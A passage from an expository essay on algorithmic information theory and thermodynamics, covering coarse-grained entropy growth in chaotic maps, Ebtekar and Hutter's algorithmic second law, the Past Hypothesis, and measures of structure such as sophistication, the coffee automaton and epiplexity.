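The same reader thought that simple fundamental laws would be surprising under the kind of prior the repair needs. This objection seems weaker. A simplicity prior still favours simple laws, because each extra bit in the laws halves a history's weight, however many digits the initial state needs. It is harder to explain why the prior would favour simple laws without also favouring simple digits. Simple digits would remove the source of new information the repair depends on.

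### Does thermodynamic entropy grow at the same rate?

Ruthenis later found support in work by Ebtekar and Hutter, in which deterministic laws look random once coarse-graining hides the fine detail, and entropy rises as a result. They write that this entropy can increase at up to the Kolmogorov-Sinai rate. If it increased at exactly that rate, measuring entropy would show how fast a history gains information, but experiments on simple maps suggest a looser connection between the two rates.

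The experiments start with many points in a single cell of a grid and follow them as they spread. The entropy is −Σ P log P, where P is the fraction of points in each cell. Without the grid, the entropy of a cloud of points would never change under laws that preserve volume. But the cloud stretches into ever thinner filaments, and once these are narrower than a cell, the grid makes the cloud look larger than it is.

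Latora and Baranger (1998), in *Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy-Rate vs. Physical Entropy*, found that entropy grows in three stages. At first, the growth rate depends on where the points start and can be above or below h. The entropy then rises at the constant rate h, and finally levels off as the points fill the available space. The middle stage can be missing if the points are already widely spread at the start.

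Latora and Baranger's simplest tests used the cat map, which stretches and folds a square, with a million points on a grid of 400 by 400 cells. They also used the standard map, in which the stretching varies from place to place. Single runs of that map differed greatly at its least chaotic setting, and the straight line appeared only in the average of 1,000 runs. They did not claim a rigorous proof, and *Interscale entanglement production in a quantum system simulating classical chaos* (2022) still describes the equality as a conjecture.

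Falcioni and colleagues looked for systems in which the equality fails, using a tent map. The map stretches the part of the interval below p by a factor of 1/p and the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that each part covers the whole interval. With p = 1/2, the stretching is the same everywhere. With p = 0.1, each step moves points in the left part ten times as far apart, but points in the right part only about 11 per cent farther apart. Some clouds have filled the interval while others have hardly begun to spread, so the average slope doesn't match h.

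| Study | System | h, in bits per step | Growth of the coarse-grained entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latora and Baranger | Cat map, four settings | 1.0 to 3.6 | Slope of h in the middle stage |
| Latora and Baranger | Standard map, three settings | 1.4 to 3.3 | Slope of h after averaging over 100 to 1,000 runs |
| Latora and Baranger | Two coupled standard maps, three settings | 1.1 to 3.5 | Slope close to h |
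| Falcioni and colleagues | Tent map, p = 1/2 | 1.0 | Slope of h until the points fill the interval |
| Falcioni and colleagues | Tent map, p = 0.1 | 0.47 | Straight line only with very small cells, then a long, slow levelling off |
| Falcioni and colleagues | A fast and a slow map, weakly coupled | 3.2 | Slope of h only until the fast variable has spread out |
| Falcioni and colleagues | Tent map with finitely many states | 0 | Almost the same as with infinitely many states |

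Falcioni and colleagues replaced the continuous interval with three million separate points. A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, so its Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is zero. Yet its coarse-grained entropy rose almost exactly as in the chaotic map. With p = 1/2, the entropy levels off after about 10 steps, but the repetition would start to show only after about 22. Rising entropy is no evidence that a history will keep gaining information, because a system with finitely many hidden digits produces the same rise.

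### A gas at equilibrium

A positive Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy doesn't show that a world has high-level structure. For a dilute gas of hard spheres at equilibrium, van Beijeren, Dorfman and colleagues, in *The Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy for Dilute Gases in Equilibrium*, derived a rate per molecule of approximately

ν × [−ln(πρσ³) + 0.562],

where ν is the number of collisions each molecule has per second, ρ is the number of molecules per unit of volume, and σ is their diameter. The logarithm is a natural one, so dividing by ln 2 gives bits. The rate is high because a collision between round objects greatly magnifies small differences in their paths, and more so the further they have travelled since their last collisions. Simulations with 32 and 108 spheres agreed very well with the logarithmic term, though less well with the constant 0.562.

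If we treat air molecules as hard spheres, the formula gives about 9 bits per molecule per collision time. The four-litre box of air would then produce about 6 × 10^33 bits per second, which would use up the full record of 2 × 10^25 bits in about three nanoseconds. The gas is already at equilibrium, so its thermodynamic entropy stays constant and nothing happens at the high level, even as its history takes longer to describe.

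These figures also show where the idea of endless digits stops applying. Forecasting more than a few nanoseconds ahead would require positions and momenta more precise than quantum mechanics allows a particle to have at once. Beyond that point, classical chaos can't supply new information, so any new information would have to come from quantum events. Ebtekar and Hutter cite an argument by the physicist Wojciech Zurek that decoherence, the process by which a quantum system becomes entangled with its surroundings, has an effect similar to coarse-graining. But if the total quantum state has a short description, as Tegmark proposes, the new information belongs only to individual branches.

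The doubling map has even less high-level structure than the gas. Someone who knows the first ten binary digits of x can predict ten steps, but knows nothing about where the point will go after that. A lone planet orbiting a star, by contrast, has a very stable high-level state and a Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy of zero.

The total rate doesn't indicate structure because it is calculated with the most revealing partition, and a high-level history uses a much coarser one. Recording the even-or-odd bit of the same box of air once a second adds nearly one incompressible bit per second, while recording its temperature adds almost none.

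## Entropy as description length and the second law

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise. Few high-level regularities hold so widely. Ebtekar and Hutter have proved a version of the law in which entropy is a description length. This links simplicity to at least one stable high-level fact about the world, but their proof starts from a coarse-graining that already behaves well, and it doesn't show why the world should have one.

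### Exact entropy never changes

Suppose a system has eight possible low-level states, and all we know is that it is in one of four of them. We are missing log2 4 = 2 bits of information. Reversible, deterministic laws never send two different states to the same state, so a thousand steps later there are still four possibilities and we are still missing 2 bits. For a gas, the number of states becomes a volume in the space of positions and momenta, which classical mechanics preserves by Liouville's theorem. This makes the second law puzzling, because a proof of it has to show that the number of possible states increases (Zurek 1989, *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*).

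Coarse-graining gets round this by using the volume of the whole cell that contains the current state. Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of that volume. If 10^23 molecules start in the left half of a box and someone removes the partition, each molecule soon has twice as much room. The cell for "gas fills the box" is therefore 2^(10^23) times as large as the cell for "gas in the left half", and Boltzmann's entropy rises by 10^23 bits. In physical units, one bit is 9.57 × 10^−24 joules per kelvin (J/K), so the rise is about 1 J/K. The exact volume hasn't changed, but like the clouds of points on a grid, it is now spread out in filaments too thin for the coarse-graining to resolve.

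How much entropy rises depends on the choice of cells. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, notes that Boltzmann's entropy is so sensitive to this choice that there is debate over whether coarse-graining is valid at all. *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014) conjectures that any generic motion of a rich enough system obeys the second law for some choice of macroscopic variables, in either direction of time. If that is right, finding a second law for some set of variables tells us little about the system.

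### From Bennett to Gács

Charles Bennett proposed in 1982 that a system's entropy should be the Kolmogorov complexity of its actual low-level state, recorded to some fixed precision. This definition requires neither probabilities nor specially chosen cells. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recounts Bennett's argument, which compares a computer memory holding the first trillion digits of π with one holding a trillion random digits. Both are in a definite state, so an entropy based on probabilities is zero for both, but only the first can be used to do work. Someone who recognises the digits can use the program for π to clear the memory reversibly. The memory, now full of zeros, can then absorb randomness from warm surroundings, which turns some of their heat into work. At room temperature each bit can supply at most about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a trillion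 bits could supply up to about 3 × 10^−9 joules.

Zurek combined Kolmogorov complexity with the older idea of missing information. He defined physical entropy as the information an observer lacks about a system plus the Kolmogorov complexity of what the observer has already recorded. Suppose each of 1,000 molecules is in either the left or the right half of a box. Before any measurement, the observer lacks 1,000 bits. Afterwards the observer has no missing information, but the record almost always takes about 1,000 bits to store, so the total is about the same. If all the molecules happen to be on the left, the record can be compressed to perhaps 20 bits, and the observer can get work out of the gas by letting it expand. The definition also accounts for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules and so seems to lower entropy without doing work. The total doesn't fall, because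 the demon's memory fills up as fast as the gas becomes ordered.

Peter Gács removed the observer in 1994 by fixing a coarse-graining in advance. The algorithmic entropy of a cell x is then

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x),

where π(x) is the volume of the cell and the logarithm is to base 2. (This π is the name of a function and has nothing to do with the number.) The first term is the number of bits it takes to say which cell the system is in, and the second is the number it takes to pick out a state inside the cell.

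The sum depends less on the choice of cells than Boltzmann's entropy does. Suppose we cut a cell into 1,024 equal parts. The volume term falls by 10 bits, but it usually takes about 10 more bits to say which part the system is in, so the total hardly changes. According to *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (2026), this is the main advantage of the definition, because the entropies for different coarse-grainings all approximate the same fine-grained quantity. *Uniform Tests and Algorithmic Thermodynamic Entropy* (2023) proves that the fine-grained entropy of a state exceeds the entropy of its cell by at most the complexity of the coarse-graining, plus a constant. So the cell's entropy can be much too low only if the coarse-graining itself takes many bits to describe.

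### Where it agrees with Boltzmann's entropy

For most purposes, the algorithmic entropy is practically equal to Boltzmann's. Suppose each cell is specified by a hundred macroscopic quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of each part of a system, to a dozen significant figures each. Naming a cell then takes about 4,000 bits, which is negligible next to the volume term of more than 10^24 bits for a box of air.

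Ebtekar and Hutter also consider very small cells of equal volume, where the volume term is the same for every cell and can be set to zero. The entropy is then K(x). One of Boltzmann's large cells contains an enormous number M of these small cells, and its Boltzmann entropy is log M. By the usual counting argument, fewer than one in 2^k of the small cells has a complexity more than k bits below log M.

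The two definitions give different values when a state has some regularity that the macroscopic quantities miss. If someone placed the molecules of a gas using the digits of π, the gas could have an ordinary temperature and pressure, and so an ordinary Boltzmann entropy, but its algorithmic entropy would be perhaps a few hundred bits. Entropies based on probabilities can also be misleading. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. An entropy averaged over both outcomes implies that the robot can do about half a charge's worth of work, when it can actually do a full charge's worth or none. The algorithmic entropy of the actual state gives the right answer in each case.

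Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the second law requires K to be uncomputable. If a program could compute large lower bounds on some other measure of entropy, a short program could search for a state with a high value and write it into blank memory, raising the entropy. A program that computes a string can also be used to erase it reversibly, so the same program could then lower the entropy again, and the measure would not obey a second law.

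### Why entropy seldom falls

The proof of the second law assumes a Markovian coarse-graining, which means that the present cell alone determines the probabilities of the next one. If all cells have the same volume, the probabilities of entering a given cell y from each possible previous cell sum to 1, because the laws preserve volume. So at most 1/p cells can lead to y with probability p or more. For example, at most four cells can each lead to y with probability 1/4 or more.

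This gives a way to describe an earlier cell x by means of a later one. Name y, list the cells that lead to y with a probability of at least p, and give the position of x on the list. The position takes at most log(1/p) bits, so if we treat the laws as given,

K(x) ≤ K(y) + log(1/p) + a constant.

If y is 50 bits simpler than x, the step from x to y therefore has a probability of at most about 2^−50. A more careful count shows that the same bound holds for the total probability of stepping from x to any cell at least 50 bits simpler. This result is called randomness conservation, and Leonid Levin proved it in 1984.

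Ebtekar and Hutter extend it to cells of different volumes and to any stretch of time. For any δ, with probability greater than 1 − δ,

S(earlier cell) − S(later cell) < log(1/δ) + K(elapsed time) + a constant.

Apart from the small terms, the probability that entropy falls by more than log(1/δ) bits is below δ. For δ = 2^−1000, this threshold is 1,000 bits, or about 10^−20 J/K. The gas that spread into the other half of its box gained 10^20 times as much entropy. Elapsed time adds only about 200 bits to the threshold, even for the age of the universe. Over 10^(10^20) moments, the chance that entropy falls by more than 0.013 J/K between any two of them is less than one in 10^(10^20). A hundredth of a gram of ice gains about that much entropy when it melts.

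The theorem limits decreases in entropy but doesn't imply that entropy will increase. A system whose entropy never changes also satisfies the theorem. Entropy rises when it starts low and the transitions are random, because complex cells vastly outnumber simple ones. The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy limits the rate of increase.

### A reversible system that looks irreversible

The Markovian assumption holds exactly in some toy systems, such as the multibaker map, which Pierre Gaspard built by linking baker's maps in a chain. The multibaker map behaves like a walker on a ring of sites who carries two endless stacks of cards, each card marked 0 or 1. The cards correspond to the binary digits of a point in the baker's map.

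At each step, the walker takes the top card from the unread stack, moves one site clockwise for a 1 or anticlockwise for a 0, and puts the card on top of the read stack. For example, starting at site 0 with the cards 1, 1, 0, 1, the walker visits sites 1, 2, 1 and 2. The rule involves no chance and loses no information, so the motion can be run backwards. To do this, the walker takes the top card from the read stack, makes the opposite move and returns the card to the top of the unread stack. In the example, this leads back through sites 1, 2 and 1 to site 0.

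Suppose we set the order of the cards by coin tosses before the start and record only the site. Each move is then clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, whatever came before, so this coarse-graining is exactly Markovian. On a ring of 1,001 sites, the walker is about equally likely to be anywhere after a few million steps, and specifying its site takes about 10 bits. If 10^23 walkers all start at site 0, each with its own cards, their entropy rises by about 10^24 bits, or 10 J/K.

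If we played this process backwards, scattered walkers would converge on site 0, because their read stacks hold the cards that moved them away. In this direction the coarse-graining isn't Markovian, since the next cards are correlated with the walkers' positions. Ebtekar and Hutter make the comparison that we can predict when a falling vase will shatter without knowing about the neighbours, but to work out when a broken vase hit the floor, it might help to know about a conversation next door in which someone described the accident.

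The asymmetry comes from the start, when the cards were independent of the sites. The read stacks were also random then, so the walkers would spread out if the motion ran backwards from the start too. Entropy rises in both directions of time from there, and Ebtekar and Hutter suggest that the Big Bang may be analogous to that starting moment.

*A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics* (Altaner and Vollmer, 2012) generalised the map from chains to networks, so that the coarse motion can follow any Markov chain. Reversible, deterministic laws are therefore compatible with a very wide range of probabilistic high-level laws. But in each case, the map's designer chooses the high-level law first and then builds the low-level rule to produce it.

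The cards are essential because if each cell fully determined the next, the complexity of the cell could hardly change, for the same reason that one simple moment makes a whole deterministic history simple. With reversible laws that fit on a few pages, the change would be at most some tens of thousands of bits, or less than 10^−18 J/K. Raising the entropy by 1 J/K would require laws that take 10^23 bits to write down. *Causality* (2016) proposes using the growth of complexity to distinguish a deterministic world from an indeterministic one, though no one could apply this criterion with certainty, because K can't be computed.

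### The theorem presupposes a high-level description

The theorem applies only to systems that have a Markovian coarse-graining, and no one knows in general which realistic systems do. It therefore can't explain why the world has a usable high-level description. It assumes one and shows that entropy calculated from that description seldom falls.

In practice, physicists choose the coarse-graining using what they already know about a system. Temperature and pressure work for a gas because the low-level states that share them mix quickly. They fail for computer memories because two memories at the same temperature can hold different data for years. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore give each setting of the memory its own cell. To make this choice, we need to know which high-level facts about the memory are stable, which is what an explanation of high-level structure was supposed to tell us. *Asymmetry,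 Abstraction, and Autonomy* (Robertson, 2018) likewise treats coarse-graining as needing its own justification, even where it yields the correct irreversible equations.

Even a Markovian coarse-graining wouldn't be enough to explain stable high-level structure. The tiny cubes that physicists often use may be approximately Markovian, but specifying which cube a gas is in takes about as many bits as recording every molecule. The theorem would hold for these cubes even in a world where no short summary predicted anything.

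Mathematicians have derived at least one high-level law for a fairly realistic system. The Boltzmann equation describes how the distribution of molecules' positions and velocities in a dilute gas changes over time. In 2024, Deng, Hani and Ma derived it over long times from the collisions of hard spheres. Their derivation doesn't rely on the world being simple, but it does assume that the molecules start out independent of one another. Dekkers and Landsman call the lack of any justification for this assumption a major conceptual problem in *Irreversibility and randomness*. The result also concerns an average over many possible gases, so it doesn't identify which individual gases obey the equation.

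### The low-entropy start

The second law also leaves open why entropy was ever low. If we know only the present high-level state of the world and give equal weight to every low-level state that fits it, then entropy will almost certainly be higher in the future. But the low-level laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the same reasoning implies that entropy was almost certainly higher in the past too. Dogramaci (2026), in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, points out that it would then follow that there were no dinosaurs and that the fossils in museums did not come from living animals. The standard way to avoid this conclusion is to accept that the universe began in a special state of low entropy, an assumption the philosopher David Albert named the Past Hypothesis.

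Simplicity does help here. If all cells have the same volume, a low-entropy cell is one with a short description, so a simplicity prior gives it far more weight than any particular high-entropy cell. In a universe that began at equilibrium, stars would not shine and nothing would leave reliable records. With a low-entropy start, visible structure can appear and disappear while entropy rises, but the low entropy doesn't determine what kind of structure appears, if any. The 10^23 walkers, for example, start with very low entropy and only spread evenly around the ring.

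The prior's support for the Past Hypothesis is also less secure than it looks. Dogramaci discusses a rival hypothesis from the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, in which the universe began at equilibrium and our surroundings are a rare fluctuation. Chen defines this fluctuation as the smallest one that would produce the kind of evidence the Past Hypothesis predicts. He argues that mentioning the Past Hypothesis in the definition doesn't make the rival less simple, because only a theory's intrinsic features should count.

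If a program of L bits can list a set of starts, the prior gives the whole set a weight of at least about 2^(−L), even if each member looks random. So the starts that lead to Chen's fluctuation aren't ruled out just because each one is complex. Their combined weight depends on how many bits it takes to define the set. The obvious definition includes the Past Hypothesis and adds an instruction about the fluctuation. If that instruction takes 100 bits, the Past Hypothesis has 2^100 times the weight. However, there might be a shorter definition that doesn't mention the Past Hypothesis, and a different choice of computer could change the lengths by more than 100 bits. Dogramaci concludes that no principled argument can justify the Past Hypothesis without casting similar doubt on our beliefs about the future, at least if the laws are symmetric in time.

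Low entropy at the start isn't enough for a second law either. If all the walkers start at site 0 and every unread card is a 1, they move round the ring together forever, and their entropy never rises by more than the few bits needed to specify their shared site. The crucial assumption for the walkers is about the cards. Wallace (2011), in *The Logic of the Past Hypothesis*, likewise argues that irreversibility requires an assumption about the early universe, but that it is a mistake to understand this assumption as a constraint on entropy.

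That assumption has to cover the cards for every later step as well as the first few. Some physicists argue only that the universe began in a typical state of its cell. Ebtekar and Hutter object that this argument works only once. It shows that entropy won't fall below its initial value, but by step 1,000 the state is no longer typical, because the cards already read contain a record of how every walker got to its site. The argument therefore can't show that entropy will be higher still at step 2,000. That conclusion requires the unread cards to keep behaving like coin tosses.

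### Independence of the initial state and the law

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics and causal inference*, propose that if whatever prepared the initial state made no use of the dynamical law, then knowing one should not help describe the other. They suggest that the same principle explains why we can sometimes tell cause from effect in data, since a cause should contain no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect.

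For reversible, deterministic laws, the principle implies that K never falls by more than a constant. Anyone who knows the law can compute the final state from the initial state and the other way round, so the two are equally complex given the law. By the principle, the initial state is just as complex without the law. The final state can't be simpler without the law than with it, so

K(initial state) = K(initial state given the law) = K(final state given the law) ≤ K(final state),

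up to a constant.

They illustrate this with particles on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. A full block of 100 by 100 particles in one corner takes about 14 bits to describe, because the lengths of its sides are enough to specify it. A typical scattering of the same 10,000 particles takes about 81,000 bits. If the scattered state were the initial one, independence would rule out a law that gathers the particles into the corner.

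But a simple deterministic law adds very little complexity, so it would turn the block into particles that only look randomly scattered. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore suggest treating the "law" as a short probabilistic law plus a long list of coin tosses that determine each outcome. For the walkers, independence then means that the starting sites contain no information about the cards.

Even so, the principle doesn't guarantee that the cards behave like coin tosses. Two objects can't share more information than the simpler one contains. A very simple stack, such as one of all 1s or one that spells out π, is therefore independent of the law in this sense, up to a few bits.

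### Typical digits and compressible digits

The second law and Ruthenis's repair of the compression argument may be incompatible. The second law requires hidden digits that behave like coin tosses, but the repair relies on an initial state whose digits have a much shorter description than coin tosses would.

The requirement for the second law may be fairly easy to meet if the starting point is drawn from a smooth probability distribution. Ebtekar showed that, for certain versions of the multibaker map, any smooth enough distribution over starting points leads to Markovian behaviour after a while. This is plausible because a smooth distribution makes the possible values of each deep digit almost equally likely, much as people's heights in micrometres end in each digit about equally often. But a simplicity prior isn't smooth, because it gives positive probability to every individual starting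 point that a program can generate.

Some of those starts are arranged so that Boltzmann's entropy later falls. For example, we can put all 10^23 walkers at site 0, fill their stacks with the output of a short program, and run the motion backwards for a billion steps. The walkers then look scattered, but if the motion runs forwards from there, they will all meet at site 0 a billion steps later. If coin tosses decided the cards, such a meeting would have a probability of about 2^(−10^24). Under the simplicity prior, this start alone might have a weight of 2^−500, because its description is so short. Boltzmann's entropy would fall by about 10 J/K as the walkers met, while the algorithmic entropy would be tiny throughout.

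Typical starting states are so numerous that their combined probability under the prior is still far greater than this one's, so someone who accepts the prior can expect the second law to hold. But the compression argument is about the exceptional starting states that have short descriptions.

Pseudorandom digits might solve this problem, since they have a short description but look like coin tosses. Dekkers and Landsman give this idea some support by showing that, in two toy models of a gas, algorithmically random low-level histories obey an irreversible high-level equation, but that this kind of randomness is stronger than the equation requires. The digits only need the right statistics. Half of them should be 1s, and longer patterns also have to occur at the right rates, because a sequence like 010101… would make a walker step back and forth forever. The known digits of π seem to have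 these statistics. If the cards contained successive stretches of π, the walkers would presumably spread round the ring just as they do with coin tosses.

So Boltzmann's entropy can obey a second law even if the initial state is very simple. Algorithmic entropy can't rise much from such a state, because the program for the cards, together with the law and the number of steps, would describe the walkers' sites at any later time. The algorithmic entropy would stay at a few hundred bits while Boltzmann's entropy rose by 10^24. Someone who knew the program could in principle gather the walkers again and recover the work.

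This doesn't rescue the compression argument, because high-level structure can shorten almost nothing when the digits are pseudorandom. If the digits behave like real coin tosses, structure can shorten the description only by fixing some of them, as the stretch of alternation did in the doubling map. A walker who moves clockwise 100 times in a row fixes 100 cards, but the high-level law gives this a probability of only 2^−100. Structure that depended on special digits would look like a series of extraordinary coincidences. The walkers' even spread, by contrast, follows from the rule for moving them, and almost any cards will produce it. Similarly, the steady temperature of a gas depends on how its molecules collide and hardly at all on exactly where they started.

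## Measures that separate structure from noise

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how much high-level structure a state has, because it is highest for random noise. A million coin tosses take several times as many bits to describe as a million bits of ordinary English text. A million zeros take very few bits, but they also have almost no structure. A measure of structure should give low values to both the tosses and the zeros, and a higher value to the text.

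A measure that discards noise, or one that limits how long a program may run, might also repair the compression argument. The problem with that argument was that, under K, a short program can run simple laws from a simple start without using any high-level facts.

### Two-part descriptions

We can describe any string x in two parts, by giving a set S that contains x and then the position of x in a list of the set's members. If S has |S| members, the position takes log |S| bits, so

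K(x) ≤ K(S) + log |S| + a constant,

where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members and halts. The set covers the regularities that x shares with the other members, and the position covers whatever is left. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, give the example of a record of observations of the planets. The laws of gravity belong in the first part, and the details of the particular observations belong in the second.

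The 1,000 variables have 10 bits each, 6 of which are the same in every variable, and together they form a string of 10,000 bits. Suppose describing the set of all strings of that length takes 20 bits, and describing the set of strings in which every variable starts with the same 6 bits takes 50 bits.

| Set that contains the string | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
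| All strings of 10,000 bits | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |
| Strings whose variables all start with the same 6 bits | 50 | 4,006 | 4,056 |
| The string alone | 4,056 | 0 | 4,056 |

The set of all strings doesn't capture the string's regularity, and the description of the set that contains only the string itself includes all the noise.

A set is sufficient if the two parts together are about as short as the shortest program for x. The last two sets in the table are sufficient. Grünwald and Vitányi call the simplest sufficient set, which takes 50 bits to describe here, the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic. The sophistication of x is the number of bits needed to describe that set. Coin tosses have almost no sophistication, because the set of all strings is sufficient for them. A string of zeros also has almost none, because its whole description is short.

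Sophistication counts the bits needed to state the regularities, which can be very different from the number of bits they save. In the example, a set that takes 50 bits to describe saves nearly 6,000 bits. A world with one powerful regularity can therefore have lower sophistication than a world with many weak ones.

### Drops in the structure function

For a string x, Kolmogorov's structure function h(α) is the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains x and takes at most α bits to describe.

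In the example, h(20) is 10,000. Each further bit can specify one more digit of the string's position, which halves the set, so h falls one bit at a time to 9,971 at α = 49. At α = 50, h drops to 4,006 because 50 bits are enough to state the regularity. It then falls one bit at a time again and reaches zero at α = 4,056.

Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, propose that sudden drops like this one mark levels of emergence. They call data emergent if its structure function has several drops. Suppose the other 4,000 bits in the example are a block of 500 bits repeated eight times, and a set that captures this regularity takes 100 bits to describe. The structure function then drops a second time, to 506 at α = 100. Someone who knew only the 50-bit set would have a correct but partial understanding of the string.

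Bédard and Bergeron prove that, up to logarithmic terms, the height of each drop equals the amount of redundancy that the new set removes. They also prove that a later set nearly determines an earlier one if the earlier set's drop came soon after the previous drop. These sets resemble the levels in Ruthenis's tower of particles, cells and organisms, but they are ordered by how many bits it takes to describe them and need not involve averaging over regions of space. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that for every shape that meets some basic constraints, some string has a structure function with that shape. We therefore can't tell from mathematics alone whether a record of the physical world would have many drops or only one.

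Bédard and Bergeron's own physical example has few drops. In their toy gas, particles move left, right, up or down on a square grid, bounce off the walls and pass through one another. The data are the particles' positions at every step. With 10,000 particles on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, recording 1,000 steps cell by cell takes about a billion bits. A far shorter description starts with the set of all histories that the rules allow for that grid size, number of particles and number of steps, which might take a few hundred bits to describe. Picking out the actual history from this set amounts to specifying the initial state, which takes about 101,000 bits.

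If a pseudorandom generator chose the initial state, a further drop occurs once the description of the set is long enough to include the generator. The regularities that shorten the record are the low-level rules, the size of the system, and the origin of the starting positions. None of these sets is described in terms of density or pressure.

### Why simple worlds have low sophistication

Sophistication stays low in any world with simple laws and a simple start, even if the laws involve chance. To explain why, Aaronson considers the set S of all states that the laws could have produced after t steps. Describing S requires only the laws, the start and the number t, so it takes about log t bits plus a constant. If the possible states are about equally likely, the actual state is almost certainly a typical member of S, so its sophistication is at most about log t. In such a world, a galaxy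 would have as little sophistication as a cloud of well-mixed gas.

Highly sophisticated strings exist. In the extreme cases that *Algorithmic Statistics* covers, the simplest sufficient set takes at least as many bits to describe as the string itself. But the known constructions of such strings are artificial. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that nobody can prove that a particular string has sophistication above a certain limit, typically a few thousand bits. This follows from the theorem that rules out proofs of large lower bounds on K.

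It's also doubtful that a highly sophisticated string would have structure in the ordinary sense. According to *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009), one can use a string's minimal sufficient statistic to work out which programs up to a certain length halt. Bédard and Bergeron accept that the sets at late drops come from programs that take unthinkably long to run, and that a 14-billion-year-old universe seems too young to have run them. They suggest that natural systems may have only fairly shallow regularities, or that the universe's initial state already contained the deep ones.

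### The coffee automaton

Aaronson took up sophistication in 2011 to answer the physicist Sean Carroll, who had asked whether there is a law behind the rise and fall of complexity in physical systems. When someone pours cream into coffee, the entropy rises until the two are fully mixed, but the cup looks most complicated halfway through, when tendrils of cream run through the coffee. The universe seems to follow the same pattern. It began as a smooth, hot plasma, now contains galaxies and stars, and will probably end as a thin, nearly uniform gas of particles.

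Aaronson conjectured that a version of sophistication with two time limits rises and then falls as the contents of the cup mix. The program that produces random members of S has to be fast, taking perhaps n log n steps for a state of n bits, and no equally fast program may pick out x from S using many fewer than log |S| bits. Without the limit on producing members, the value could never rise much above log t. Without the limit on picking out x, it would probably keep rising after the cup was mixed, because a slow program could use regularities in x that the fast one did not capture.

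Nobody knows how to compute this quantity, so *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) tests a cruder one on a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is an n by n grid of cells that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step swaps one pair of neighbouring cells that hold different liquids. In the non-interacting version, each step moves every cream particle one cell in a random direction, and any number of particles can share a cell.

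They measured "apparent complexity", which is the compressed size of a smoothed image of the cup. To smooth the image, they replaced each cell with the average of a small square of cells around it and sorted the averages into three shades: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They then compressed the result with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. They estimated the entropy from the compressed size of the original, unsmoothed grid.

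The entropy estimate rose in both versions, while the apparent complexity rose and then fell. The peak was proportional to the cup's width, n, and the time to reach it was proportional to n².

Some of this peak came from rounding. Where a smooth gradient crosses the boundary between two shades, tiny fluctuations cause neighbouring cells to round to different shades, and the resulting ragged line takes many bits to store. Aaronson and colleagues therefore switched to seven shades and let a cell move by one shade to match most of its row. The value for the non-interacting version then stayed low throughout, but the value for the interacting version still peaked.

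They also proved that apparent complexity stays small in the non-interacting version, on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. By symmetry, the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. The particles move independently, so the amount in a large enough square is almost certainly close to the expected amount. With ten shades and a grid a million cells wide, squares a few hundred cells across are large enough. A program given n and t can therefore calculate the whole smoothed image, apart from rounding, and the image's K is at most log n + log t + a constant.

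The peak in the interacting version turned out to be an error. A few days after the paper appeared, the probability theorist Brent Werness found that apparent complexity stays small there too. Aaronson explained in a blog post with the same title as the paper that this follows from a 2009 theorem by Liggett, and that the remaining peak probably came from rounding that the correction had failed to remove. He still expects complexity to rise and fall in other systems, and suggested testing a tendril of cream whose tip moves randomly through the coffee.

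The corrected result also shows that apparent complexity is a poor guide to whether a world is well-abstracting. Anyone who knows the size of the cup and the elapsed time can predict the smoothed image almost exactly, so the cup has a very stable high-level state and very low apparent complexity. High apparent complexity would mean that the cup had a lot of high-level detail, such as the paths of the tendrils, that nobody could calculate from the start. The measure also depends on a choice of smoothing. Aaronson and colleagues justify averaging over neighbouring cells on the grounds that cells affect only their neighbours, which is a fact about the laws rather than about simplicity.

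Light-cone complexity, another measure they discuss, was proposed by Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger and comes closer to measuring stability. It is the mutual information between everything that could have influenced a point and everything the point could influence later. It is low both for a world in which nothing happens and for pure noise. But it would remain high in a fully mixed cup where only one particle moved at each step, because the random arrangement would hardly change from one moment to the next. The cup's past would predict its future, but the prediction would require a long description of the arrangement.

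### Limits on time and memory

Bennett's logical depth measures a program's running time instead of its length. The depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to print it, or the least time that any program almost as short needs. A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses are both shallow, because a program can print either in about as many steps as the string has digits. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run.

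Something can have visible structure without being deep. Aaronson argues that a half-mixed cup of coffee and cream could be shallow, because a program that has the outlines of the tendrils can quickly fill in the two liquids at random. A string can also look like noise and still be fairly deep. For example, rule 30's row of cells after 1,000 steps is about 2,000 cells wide, but its short program has to compute about a million cells to produce it.

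Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a given number of steps. A memory-bounded version limits storage instead. If the time limit is strict enough, the program cannot simulate the physical laws from the initial state. Aaronson therefore expects the bounded complexity of a state to grow much faster than log t, as entropy does.

Bounded complexity is still highest for noise, so it doesn't isolate structure. It is also low for the output of a good pseudorandom generator, because the generator is a short, fast program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. But an observer who doesn't know the seed can't feasibly distinguish that string from coin tosses.

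### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues deal with both problems by defining structure in terms of prediction. Their observer looks for a program P that runs within a time limit and gives a probability to every possible value of the data X. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

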